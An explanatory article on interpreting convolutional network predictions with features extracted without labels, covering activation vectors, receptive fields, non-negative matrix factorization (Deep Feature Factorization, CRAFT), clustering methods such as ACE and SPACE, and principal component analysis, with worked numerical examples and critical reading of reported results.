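# Explaining a convolutional network's predictions with visual features extracted from it without labels

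## CNN backbones, activation maps and explanations of a prediction

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by sliding small grids of learned weights across it, layer after layer. Its last layers turn the result into an output, which may be a class such as "dalmatian" or, in networks with a language component, a caption or the answer to a question about the image. Explaining a single prediction means identifying what in the image led to that output and how much each part contributed. A part's contribution, expressed as a number, is called an attribution.

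An explanation needs units to which it can attribute a prediction. Single pixels mean nothing on their own. Labelling parts such as "head" or "wheel" by hand takes a lot of work, and the network may not use them. So researchers have looked for units inside the network, using algorithms that search its internal values, without labels, for patterns that recur across positions and images. Each pattern is an extracted feature, which many papers call a "concept".

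### From pixels to activation vectors

The network receives a colour photograph as a block of numbers, height × width × 3, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel. At each position in this block, a convolutional layer multiplies every number inside a small window, often 3 × 3, by a learned weight and adds up the results. One set of weights produces one value per position, and the grid of these values is called a channel. A layer has many sets of weights, so its output is another block, height × width × channels, whose values are the layer's activations.

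The grid shrinks through the network because some layers move the window several positions at a time (this step is called the stride) and others merge neighbouring values. The number of channels usually grows. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) gives a figure of around 256 or 512 for deep layers. In VGG-16, a widely studied network from 2014, one step on the final grid corresponds to 32 pixels of the photograph, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes a 7 × 7 grid. With 512 channels, the grid holds 49 lists of 512 numbers.

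Each of those lists is an activation vector. Just as three numbers describe the colour of a pixel in the original photograph, 512 numbers describe the patch of image around a position in a deep layer. The layer applies the same weights everywhere, so the fortieth number results from the same calculation at every position in every photograph. Collins and colleagues could therefore pool vectors from many images in one space and look for groups and directions there. Vectors that lie close together come from patches for which the network computes nearly the same description, even if their pixels look different.

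Many CNNs also pass each value through a function called ReLU, max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each channel's value at a position is then zero or positive, so an algorithm such as non-negative matrix factorization can split the activations into parts that add up without cancelling. This works only for values taken after the ReLU, because the sums that go into it can be negative.

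How big is the patch, though? The region of the image that can affect a value at all is its receptive field, and its width follows from the window widths k and the strides s of the layers below. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive it for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

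Three layers with 3 × 3 windows and stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. If the first two have stride 2 instead, it is 15 pixels wide. Real networks are much deeper. Araujo and colleagues list receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 (a 2015 network used very often in this literature) and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet v2. In the newer networks on their list, the receptive field usually covers the whole input image.

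A vector can still be treated as describing a patch, because influence inside its receptive field is very uneven. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much a value changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the value along many paths through the layers and pixels at the edge along very few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. For a stack of n similar layers, the radius of real influence grows with √n while the nominal field grows with n, so the fraction of the field that is used shrinks as the network gets deeper. The proof needs simplifying assumptions, such as no nonlinearities and the same weights in every layer, but networks with random weights and ReLU came close to the predicted result. Training then widens the effective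 field in some deep networks. A "patch" is therefore an area without a sharp boundary, and weak influence may come from pixels across the picture. If an extracted feature is strong over a dog's ear, the ear is the most likely source but not the only possible one.

The network can be divided into a backbone, which turns the image into activations, and an output part, which turns the activations into a prediction. In ResNet-50, the output part only averages the activation vectors over all positions and computes one weighted sum per class, called the class score or logit. In a captioning model, it is a whole language generator. An analyst can change the image and rerun the entire network, or change the activations and rerun only the output part.

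### What a saliency map leaves out

A familiar way to explain a prediction is with a saliency map, an overlay that colours pixels by their attribution. One common method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, and others weight the channels of a late layer and enlarge the result. Both kinds of map show which locations mattered, but not which property of those locations mattered.

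Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examine a bird that a network correctly classified as a Northern Flicker. The saliency map highlighted the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or how much the feathers counted by comparison. Maps for other birds highlighted the head or upper body almost regardless of species. When Achtibat and colleagues split the attribution by channel, they found that a dotted texture on the body made the largest single contribution. In a second example, a network assigned three faces to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three maps highlighted the eyes. They interpreted the channels as showing that the evidence was large irises in the first face, more visible white of the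 eye in the second, and wrinkles and tear sacs in the third.

Other methods don't use the network's internals. They hide parts of the image, rerun the model and record how the output changes. Doing this pixel by pixel is infeasible because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added pixel, so people group pixels into superpixels and hide or show each group as a whole. The simplest superpixels are the squares of a grid. A grid ignores the image's content, so an object that straddles a grid line is split between two squares, each of which also contains some background.

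*Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of square superpixels splitting an object. The researchers explained a vision-and-language model's answer, "drinking", to a question about what the person in a photograph was doing. With 12 square superpixels, the credit for the glass was spread over several squares. With 11 regions built from extracted features, the glass fell into one region, "with some noise". This is a single example that the researchers chose. A finer grid would fit objects more closely, but each added square doubles the number of combinations, from 4,096 with 12 squares to about 18 billion billion with 64. When Cafagna and colleagues raised the number of squares to 16, 64 and 256 but kept the budget at 2,048 samples, they got explanations they call unreliable. Superpixels that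 follow colour and edges cut objects less crudely, but they still come from the pixels and carry no information about what the network groups together.

### Why not use single channels?

A network's channels can be used as units of explanation without any extraction, but many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts findings by Dreyer and colleagues (2024) from the penultimate layer of ResNet-50. Unit 1929 had high values for lipstick and for wild boars, and unit 1506 for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Crediting a prediction to unit 1506 therefore explains very little. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) also summarises earlier evidence suggesting that most concepts activate several channels, so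 that no single channel fully represents such a concept.

Part of the reason is that the next layer takes weighted sums over channels, so one could describe the same activations along rotated axes, adjust the next weights to match and get identical sums. That step doesn't favour the channel axes. ReLU does favour them somewhat, since it acts on each channel separately, but evidently not enough to prevent polysemantic channels. Another possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels by letting them overlap. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that channels can be polysemantic even when a clean set of directions exists at some other angle. In that case an algorithm only has to find the right axes, whereas under superposition it has to look for more features than there are channels.

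Channels may still be suitable units for explaining predictions. The flicker and age examples above are channel-by-channel explanations, and they are quite readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that single neurons in language models form as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, one of the main extraction tools. That result may or may not carry over to image networks.

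*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) scored how similar the image parts that most strongly activate a unit are to one another, though in a vision transformer (a network that processes image patches without relying on convolution) rather than a CNN. The raw units of the DINOv2 model scored 36, and a variant of matrix factorization scored 51. A basic sparse autoencoder scored only 19, so extraction does not guarantee cleaner features. Replacing the original activations with the factorized ones also lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%. The paper's own method, which splits each unit into subunits that sum exactly to the original, scored 65 with no loss of accuracy. Channels therefore look like a poor default, but any replacement needs to be shown to be better.

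Supervised methods interpret a network using concepts that people have chosen and labelled in advance. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes the two best known. Network Dissection needs images in which people have outlined every instance of each concept at the pixel level. It keeps the positions where a channel reaches its highest values, measures how far they overlap with the outlines, and reports the channel as a detector of the concept if the overlap passes a threshold. Concept activation vectors need only a set of images showing a concept, such as stripes, and a set of other images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The analyst then checks whether a small step in that direction raises or lowers the class score. Such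 methods can be very informative. In an example from *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the supplied concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. But if the network relies on something nobody thought to label, these methods will not find it.

### Two routes from features to an explanation

Suppose an algorithm has found a dozen features without labels. There are two quite different things to do with them.

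Cafagna and colleagues turn the extracted features back into regions of the image. They take a feature's strength at each position, enlarge this to the size of the image (a heat map) and apply a threshold to select pixels (a mask). These masks replace the grid squares. The analyst hides some of the regions, reruns the whole model and compares the outputs. The effect is then divided among the regions using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. This works whatever the output part of the model is, so it can be used for captions.

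The other approach rewrites each activation vector as a combination of the extracted features, without going back to the pixels. It then divides the class score among the strengths of these features, which are the variables of the explanation. Gupta and Narayanan describe Invertible Concept-based Explanation (ICE), which builds such variables by matrix factorization. If the output part of the network only averages and takes weighted sums, as in ResNet-50, the division is simple arithmetic, with a remainder for whatever the features do not capture.

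The methods measure different things. Hiding the region with the spots also hides much of the ox, so a fall in the dalmatian score could come from the lost pattern, the lost animal or the unnatural-looking hole in the picture. Dividing the score gives a separate number for the pattern, but that number describes activations. Finding where in the image it came from still requires a heat map, which is blurred by the receptive field.

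### Whose features are they?

Papers in this area often call the extracted features the network's own, which is partly right, since the activations come from the network. "Without labels" refers to the extraction. The network learned from labelled images, but no annotator tells the extraction algorithm what to look for, and Collins and colleagues used labelled object parts only to evaluate the results. The features they found were not limited to the training classes. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, grouped matching parts of the pyramids and of the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet class.

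Features extracted without labels still depend on a person's choice of layer, algorithm, images and, in most of these methods, number of features. The images limit what the algorithm can find. The layer matters too. In *Visual-TCAV*, the concept "car" was hard to detect in early layers, although their maps were more finely grained. Collins and colleagues tried different numbers of features on photographs of gymnasts. One feature covered most of the body, two separated the midsection from the limbs, and three separated the arms from the legs. When they used four, the fourth covered the balance beam. All of these divisions fit the same activations at different levels of detail, so the fit alone doesn't show which one is the network's own.

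A feature also does not have to correspond to anything people have a word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts something as a concept whether or not it has a natural human description, and notes that researchers have mostly studied concepts that have one. Cafagna and colleagues call the features they extract semantic visual priors, meaning what the backbone has learned to group together, and warn that these may not match what a person would expect to find in the image.

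## Splitting activations into parts with non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two much smaller tables. People had used it for years on sound recordings, documents and photographs of faces before applying it to neural networks. When the table holds a network's activations, NMF produces a handful of patterns, called factors, and the amount of each factor in every patch of every image. Deep Feature Factorization (DFF), which Collins and colleagues published in 2018, is a simple version of this method.

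### From activations to factors and heat maps

In the first step of DFF, Collins and colleagues stack the activation vectors from all the images into a matrix A, with one row for each of the h × w positions in each image. With n images of the same size, A has n·h·w rows and c columns, one per channel. The images can also differ in size, since that only changes how many rows each one adds. For ten photographs with 7 × 7 grids and 512 channels, A has 490 rows and 512 columns. A contains no information about which positions were neighbours, so shuffling its rows would leave the factors unchanged.

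The analyst then picks a number of factors, k, and an algorithm searches for two matrices H and W that

minimise ‖A − HW‖² subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here ‖A − HW‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of HW. W has k rows and c columns. Each row is a factor, which is a list of c numbers just like an activation vector. H has one row per position and one column per factor, and its entries are the amounts. The activation vector at position i is then approximately

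Aᵢ ≈ Hᵢ₁W₁ + Hᵢ₂W₂ + … + HᵢₖWₖ.

A column of H holds the strength of one factor at every position. Putting these values back in their original places and enlarging the grids by interpolation gives one heat map of the factor per image.

With k = 4, H and W for the ten photographs contain 4,008 numbers in total, while A contains 250,880. The product of H and W can therefore only approximate A, and the factors leave out part of the activations.

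Requiring non-negative numbers makes it easier to say what each factor contributes to a patch, because the factors can't cancel one another. Without that constraint, principal component analysis gives the closest fit, but its components can partly cancel. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) note in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that NMF represents the activations less efficiently for the same number of factors. They accept this because, in their experience, the factors seem more independent of one another and more meaningful, though they don't measure either.

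The objective also determines what the factors describe. The squared error depends only on the activations, so a channel with large values weighs heavily in the fit even if it has almost no effect on the network's output. Olah and colleagues point out that one could instead factorize the gradient, which would favour groups that could change the network's behaviour, or the attributions, which would favour groups that caused the present output. DFF fits the activations, so a clear factor with a clean heat map may have contributed little to the prediction.

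### A 2 × 2 example

Suppose a layer has three channels and a 2 × 2 grid of positions. The activation vectors are (4,2,0) and (2,1,0) in the top row, and (0,1,3) and (2,2,3) in the bottom row. With k = 2, the factors (2,1,0) and (0,1,3) reproduce all four vectors exactly. The first factor could represent fur and the second grass.

| Position | Activation vector | Amount of (2,1,0) | Amount of (0,1,3) |
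|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4,2,0) | 2 | 0 |
| Top right | (2,1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (0,1,3) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | (2,2,3) | 1 | 1 |

The two columns of amounts are the columns of H. When they are reshaped into the grid, the fur map has 2, 1 in the top row and 0, 1 in the bottom row, and the grass map has 0, 0 in the top row and 1, 1 in the bottom row. The bottom right patch contains both fur and grass, as it might if it showed a paw on a lawn. NMF can represent this mixture, unlike a method that assigns each position to a single group, because a position can have positive amounts of several factors.

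The middle channel has a positive value in both factors. Its value of 2 at the bottom right is the sum of 1 from fur and 1 from grass, so a heat map of that channel alone would mix the two. Factorization separates them by using the other channels.

### How the algorithm finds the two matrices

Collins and colleagues used a method with multiplicative updates. It starts from positive numbers in H and W and alternates between two steps:

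H ← H · (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

W ← W · (HᵀA) / (HᵀHW)

The products inside the brackets are ordinary matrix products, the superscript T swaps rows and columns, and the multiplication and division outside the brackets work entry by entry. The numerator measures how well a factor matches the data, and the denominator how well it matches the current approximation. If the approximation contains too little of a factor at some position, the fraction exceeds 1 and the amount grows, and if it contains too much, the amount shrinks. The entries stay non-negative because each update multiplies positive numbers by positive fractions.

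An update can be worked out by hand with W fixed at the example's two factors and every amount in H starting at 1. At the top left position, the numerators are 10 and 2 and the denominators are 6 and 11, so the amounts change from (1, 1) to (1.67, 0.18). A second update gives (1.96, 0.10), close to the exact answer of (2, 0). At the bottom right, (1, 1) is already correct, so both fractions equal 1 and the amounts stay the same.

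In a real factorization W is unknown too, so the algorithm updates the two matrices in turn. Neither update can increase the squared error. But the problem is convex only when one matrix is fixed, so the algorithm may settle in a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error but a very different pair of matrices might fit better. Different starting values can therefore give different factors. The calculation is fast. With k = 5, Collins and colleagues processed over 6,000 images at once on a single graphics card, in less than a millisecond per image.

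### Why the factors depend on the images

A perfect fit may not determine the factors uniquely. In the example, suppose that the bottom left patch, the only one with grass alone, is missing from the data. The original factors still reproduce the other three vectors exactly, but the factors (2,1,0) and (2,2,3) do too, with the amounts (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second factor has changed from "grass" to "fur and grass together", and the heat map for fur no longer covers the bottom right patch. Any second factor between these two, such as (1,1.5,3), also works. All these solutions have zero error, so the error can't be used to choose between them.

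With all four patches, the alternative fails, because making (0,1,3) out of (2,2,3) would require subtracting (2,1,0). Two properties of the full data pin the factors down. Each factor occurs alone at some position, so neither can absorb any of the other. Each also has a channel that is zero in the other factor, so a "purer" version of either would contain a negative number. (Doubling a factor and halving its amounts is always possible, but this changes nothing that matters.)

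Real activations are noisier, and the factorization only approximates them, but the same ambiguity can occur. If a network was trained on thousands of photographs of lawns, but the photographs in the analysis show grass only under dogs, the factorization may combine grass and paws into one factor. An analyst could easily mistake this effect of the chosen photographs for a property of the network.

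Some variants of NMF add a sparsity penalty, which favours solutions with small or few non-zero entries. This can decide between the solutions, but the result depends on the penalty. For the three remaining patches, the entries of H and W add up to 12 for the solution with (0,1,3) and 14 for the one with (2,2,3), so a penalty on both matrices favours the separate grass factor. If every factor is instead scaled to length 1 and only the amounts in H are penalised, the totals are about 12.1 and 10.8, which favours the combined factor. Neither penalty uses information about how the network treats grass.

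### One image or many

Collins and colleagues factorize a whole set of images jointly. Each image has its own rows in H, but all the images share W, so a given factor has the same channel values in every image and its heat maps are directly comparable. This lets DFF match a head in one image with a head in another. With more images, each pattern is also more likely to occur alone in at least one of them. But the same k factors have to cover more varied content, so a detail that matters in only one image may not get its own factor.

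Factorizing one image at a time avoids this competition. Olah and colleagues did this for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, to reduce a layer's tens of thousands of values to a few groups that a person can take in. They say reusing these groups on another image would not be effective, because each image needs its own. Separate groups for each image suit an interface for exploring a single prediction, but they give no direct way to check whether the network relies on the same feature in other images.

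Two works applied NMF to the activations of a pre-trained network before DFF did, although Collins and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had proposed this. Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann did it in 2017 in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, which Collins and colleagues also used. Olah and colleagues published their article in March 2018, and DFF appeared at a conference that September. DFF added joint factorization, since both earlier works solved for each image separately.

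Kolouri and colleagues needed several extra steps to connect their images. They factorized each image into five or seven components, depending on the dataset, and used a blob detector to cut out the regions where a component was strong. They passed these patches through the network, averaged the activations at several depths, and clustered the resulting lists of 1,472 numbers. The clusters corresponded to things like car wheels, hats, legs and construction cranes, though no one had labelled these in the images.

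They then counted how often each cluster occurred in an image and gave these counts to the classifier as additional input. VGG-19's accuracy on six classes related to driving rose from 85.18% to 91.49%. For three ResNets, the gain was less than one percentage point. The large gain for VGG-19 makes these features harder to use as explanations, because they probably carry information that the original classifier was not using.

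Gildenblat and Hadar (2024), in *Segmentation by Factorization*, faced the matching problem with microscope images of tissue. When they factorized each image separately, the tumour factor could come first in one image and third in another. They tried two remedies, both using reference vectors obtained by clustering the activations of tissue samples from 11,000 slides. In one, they factorized each image freely and matched every factor to the most similar reference vector. In the other, they set W equal to the reference vectors and solved only for the heat maps. Holding W fixed gave better agreement with expert outlines in every setting they tested, across breast and lung tissue, a ResNet and two vision transformers. This may be largely because the reference vectors came from far more tissue than any single image contains.

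Vision transformers, unlike ResNets, can have negative values in the layers that Gildenblat and Hadar used, so the two replaced these values with zero before factorizing. They call this the simplest choice. It also removes from the explanation anything the network represents with negative values.

There are two ways to locate W's factors in a new image. One is to find the non-negative amounts that best reproduce each activation vector, as in the hand calculation above. The other, used by Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, is to multiply each activation vector by each factor, channel by channel, and add up the results. This is faster but gives a different map when factors share channels. For the pure fur vector (4,2,0), it gives 10 for fur and 2 for grass, although the exact amounts are 2 and 0. The grass map would have small positive values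 over fur because both factors use the middle channel.

### How well the factors matched objects and parts

Collins and colleagues tested DFF on iCoseg, a collection of small image sets, each showing the same subject on one occasion. They picked five sets of between 5 and 41 images and outlined the parts by hand. To compare a factor with the outlines, they turned its heat maps into masks and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area the mask and outline share divided by the total area they cover together.

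With k = 1, the single factor usually covers the main object, although it can cover the background instead. Collins and colleagues therefore compared the factorization with three earlier methods for finding the common object in a set of images. The table gives IoU in percent. "Refined" means that they adjusted the blurry heat maps with a post-processing step that also uses the original image.

| Image set | DFF | DFF, refined | Best earlier method |
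|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65 | 76 | 75 |
| Pyramids | 57 | 70 | 57 |
| Taj Mahal | 41 | 51 | 91 |
| Gymnasts | 43 | 52 | 94 |
| Statue of Liberty | 49 | 62 | 94 |

The paper calls these results comparable with those of earlier methods, which is accurate for elephants and pyramids but overstates the results for the rest. The best earlier method on the Taj Mahal and the Statue of Liberty was trained on outlined objects, but a method without such training scored 89 and 92.

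Part of the shortfall may come from the size of the masks. Collins and colleagues kept the pixels above the 75th percentile of a factor's values across the set, so a mask covers about a quarter of all pixels however large the object is. If the object fills half the pixels, a mask of that size cannot score above 50%.

For parts, Collins and colleagues raised the number of factors, k, and measured how well each factor matched its single best part. The best k was between 3 and 5. This range depends on the annotated outlines as well as on the network, because with more factors DFF starts to separate regions such as the ankle and thigh, which the annotation counts as one part. The scores also varied with the depth of the layer and with the network. The VGG networks performed similarly, while ResNet-101 scored distinctly lower. Collins and colleagues do not explain this result, which is awkward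 because later work applies the method mostly to ResNets.

A larger test used photographs of cows and horses from PASCAL-Parts, a dataset with detailed outlines of object parts. Collins and colleagues looked at the heat maps of only five of about 140 images to decide which factor was the head, which the neck and torso, and which the legs. They compared refined DFF with a supervised method that had built-in assumptions about the size and symmetry of body parts. Refined DFF did better on cow heads, scoring 45.20% against 41.55%. The supervised method did better on cow legs, with 30.98% against 24.60%, and on horse heads, with 47.21% against 31.05%. DFF's results are quite good for a method that was never given an outline of a leg, but a leg factor used to explain a prediction is likely to include a lot that isn't leg.

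A factor can be meaningful even when its overlap is low. On motorbikes with k = 3, two factors matched "wheel", and the heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheels and the other the bottom. With k = 4, a factor for people appeared, since people occur in 60% of the motorbike photographs. One factor for aeroplanes consistently picked out the landing wheels but still scored poorly because the heat map was too coarse for such small objects.

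PASCAL VOC 2007 is the one test in which DFF beat all its competitors on average. It has 20 classes with between 69 and 2,008 images each, and the task is to draw a box around the common object. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeds 50%. DFF with k = 1 got 42.87% right, or 43.51% after refinement, against 41.97% for the best earlier method. This margin is small, and the gap between DFF and its competitors varies widely by class. DFF scored 67% on dogs, against 51% for the best competitor, but only 46% on cars, against 65%. Every method did badly on chairs, and unrefined DFF located just 4% of them.

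Collins and colleagues also conclude that the factors form a hierarchy, based on splits like that of the gymnasts' bodies as k rises. The algorithm starts afresh for every k and doesn't force the new factors to fit inside the old ones, so it is informative when they do. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) use a variant that allows negative values in the factors and report a similar result for language models, where related features reuse the same combinations of neurons. This makes it less likely that the hierarchy is peculiar to photographs or to one network, though it doesn't show which level a given prediction depends on.

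### CRAFT: factorizing crops and splitting a factor again

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, kept the NMF objective but changed what goes into the rows of A. Their procedure explains one class at a time:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut random rectangular crops from them and resize each crop to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through the backbone and average the activation vectors of each crop over all its positions, so that every crop yields a single row of A.
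4. Factorize A. Each factor now has a strength for every crop, and the crops with the highest strengths show what it stands for.

The first step makes the method independent of the dataset's labels and keeps the network's mistakes in the analysis. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Judging by their crops, the two most influential factors were dirt and the ski trousers of people clearing snow. An analysis of correctly labelled shovels would also have included such people, but explaining how the network applies the class requires including the astronaut too.

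CRAFT uses crops to avoid a problem with an earlier method, Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which cuts out irregular segments and fills the rest of the frame with a uniform value. Such frames were not in the network's training data, so its activations may reflect the filling. Crops are more familiar input, since many networks are trained on them. But a rectangular crop usually contains more than one thing, and averaging activations over its positions mixes them. The averaging also removes the positions from H, so CRAFT needs a separate calculation to trace a factor back to pixels, whereas DFF gets its heat maps directly.

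Fel and colleagues give another reason for using crops. They say that in ICE, which also uses matrix factorization, grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom become different concepts. Factorizing activations by position, as DFF does, would not cause this by itself, because two identical activation vectors get the same best-fitting amounts of each concept wherever they come from. The activations for the two areas of grass would have to differ, which is possible because each vector also depends on the surrounding parts of the image. This may be why DFF divided motorbike wheels into top and bottom.

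CRAFT's main addition is a way to split a factor that people find hard to interpret. Layers closer to a classifier's output represent images of the same class more similarly, which helps the final layers separate that class from the others. A single factor can therefore combine distinct things within the class. To split it, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops in which the factor is strongest and factorize again, using the crops' activations from an earlier layer, where images of the class are less alike. The analyst can split any of the resulting sub-factors in the same way.

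CRAFT's procedure creates a hierarchy because each set of sub-factors describes a subset of the parent factor's crops, whereas in DFF any nesting has to emerge from separate factorizations of the same layer. CRAFT reduces the problem of choosing a layer in advance, but a person still has to decide which factors are unclear enough to split. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents the method in the same form, including the requirement that the activations be non-negative.

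To test whether splitting helps, Fel and colleagues showed volunteers five crops from one class, four from one factor and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Among 36 machine-learning experts, accuracy was 70.19% for the original factors and 74.81% for the sub-factors, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Among 37 people without that background, accuracy rose from 61.08% to 67.03% (p = 0.043). Both groups already found the original factors fairly coherent, and the evidence that splitting improves them is weak.

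In another task, the volunteers saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the crops of its sub-factor or with those of the parent. They chose the sub-factor about three quarters of the time in both groups (p < 0.001). This result is statistically much stronger but less surprising, because a narrower set that includes the crop will usually resemble it more closely than a broad one does. A split made by some other method might have done equally well.

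## Finding features by clustering, principal components and rotated axes

NMF describes a patch as a sum of non-negative parts, but a network might not store image content that way. Clustering relies on a simpler assumption, that patches with similar content have nearby activation vectors, and treats each group of nearby vectors as a feature. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Methods developed since 2023 rotate the axes of the activation space so that each patch scores highly on only a few of them.

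### Clustering pieces of images

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, divides vectors into K groups. It starts from K centres, usually random ones, and repeats two steps: assign each vector to its nearest centre, then move each centre to the mean of its vectors. Neither step can increase the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²,

where c(i) is the centre of the group that contains xᵢ. The result is one group label per vector, plus the centres.

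For the four patches of fur and grass from the NMF example, the best division with K = 2 puts (4,2,0) and (2,1,0) in one group and (0,1,3) and (2,2,3) in the other. The last patch contains equal amounts of fur and grass, but k-means counts it as grass, so the description omits its fur. K-means also treats differences in strength as distance. The two fur patches have the same pattern at different strengths, yet they are as far apart as the pure grass patch and the mixed one.

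Mixed patches are less of a problem if someone cuts up the images first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, did this in their method ACE, which explains one class at a time:

1. Take 50 training images of the class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. The three sizes are meant to capture objects, parts and textures. This gives about 7,250 segments per class.
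2. Place each segment on a grey background and enlarge it to the network's input size, ignoring its aspect ratio.
3. Run the segments through the network and record the activations of a late layer.
4. Group the activations by k-means with K = 25, and keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre.
5. Discard groups that are too small or that come from too few images.

The last step removes groups such as the many segments of a patch of grass that appears in a single photograph of a police van. These segments form a tidy group because they resemble one another, but the group provides little information about police vans. Each remaining feature has a set of example segments, and ACE ranks the features with an importance score.

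The groups are easy to recognise. Thirty people picked the odd one out from sets of six images and were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. But ACE had already discarded all but the 40 most typical segments of each group, so the result is better evidence about the cores of the clusters than about everything k-means put in them.

Some groups also looked like duplicates. For one class, ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate features. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently. It may not, because k-means always produces 25 groups and has to split some features if the class has fewer than 25 distinct ones.

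### What enlarging a segment distorts

Step 2 of ACE changes the size and shape of the segments the network receives. A segment 30 pixels wide becomes roughly ten times wider, and a narrow strip of a wheel is stretched until it no longer looks round. Grouping by activations then works only if the network computes similar activations for the same thing at different sizes. Sometimes it does. For example, ACE put two car windows in one group although one was twice as big as the other. In other settings, size matters for telling features apart, because a small hole in a metal part may be a normal feature and a large one a defect.

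Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, developed an alternative for industrial quality control. They object to the enlarging and to the superpixels, whose borders follow edges and so separate a crack or a bend from its surroundings.

SPACE instead cuts each image into a grid of squares and keeps the 10% with the highest values on a saliency map for the class. It fills an input image with copies of each kept square, so that everything stays at its original scale. PCA reduces the activations for each tiled image to 30 numbers, and a clustering algorithm called OPTICS then looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. Unlike k-means, OPTICS doesn't need the number of groups in advance, can find groups that aren't round, and can leave stray points ungrouped.

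Tiling also creates seams where the copies meet. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that seams rarely matter in quality control, where the defects are local shapes. They also say that a tile produces activations like those of the original patch as long as it is larger than the receptive field needed for the important features. Their own tiles may not meet this condition. A 210-pixel-wide photograph of concrete, cut into a 6 × 6 grid, gives tiles 35 pixels wide, while VGG-16 has a nominal receptive field of 212 pixels. The effective field is smaller, but the researchers clustered activations from the layer just before the output, which combines information from all positions, so those activations describe 36 copies of a patch at once.

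To compare the methods, they trained three network architectures, each from ten random seeds, on photographs of cracked concrete and of metal nuts. They inspected every group by eye and called it aligned if it matched the intended meaning of the class. For the metal nuts, SPACE with a 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 grid found a single group, which was aligned. The best version of ACE found about ten groups, and half of them were aligned.

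This result favours SPACE partly because of how Posada-Moreno and colleagues define success. In their concrete examples, 80% of ACE's groups showed undamaged concrete. The network may well group such patches together, so finding these groups isn't an error, but they count against ACE. SPACE's saliency filter removes most of these patches before clustering. SPACE also changes the cutting, selection, resizing and clustering all at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from preserving scale.

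### Principal components and cancellation

PCA uses the same matrix A as NMF, with one activation vector per row. It first subtracts the mean vector from every row, which gives A′, and then looks for H and W that

minimise ‖A′ − HW‖², where the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

The rows of W are the components, and the entries of H are each patch's scores on them. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the best solution directly, without a random start. Computing more components doesn't change the earlier ones.

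Principal component analysis minimizes the same error as NMF but allows negative entries in both matrices. For the four patches of fur and grass, the first component is (0.68, 0.10, −0.72), and it accounts for 81% of the variation. Fur raises a patch's score on this component, and grass lowers it.

| Position | Content | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 fur | 2.50 |
| Top right | 1 fur | 1.04 |
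| Bottom left | 1 grass | −2.50 |
| Bottom right | 1 fur, 1 grass | −1.04 |

In the bottom right patch, fur and grass partly cancel in the first component's score. The score is what a patch with only a little grass would get, although this patch contains as much grass as the one beside it. The second component corrects for this. In the first channel, which belongs to fur, the first component contributes −0.71 to this patch and the second contributes +0.71, so the channel stays at its mean value of 2. Together the two components reproduce all four patches exactly, but neither score measures how much fur a patch contains.

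PCA is further restricted because its components must be at right angles to each other. The original factors (2,1,0) and (0,1,3) share the middle channel, so they are not at right angles and PCA could never return both.

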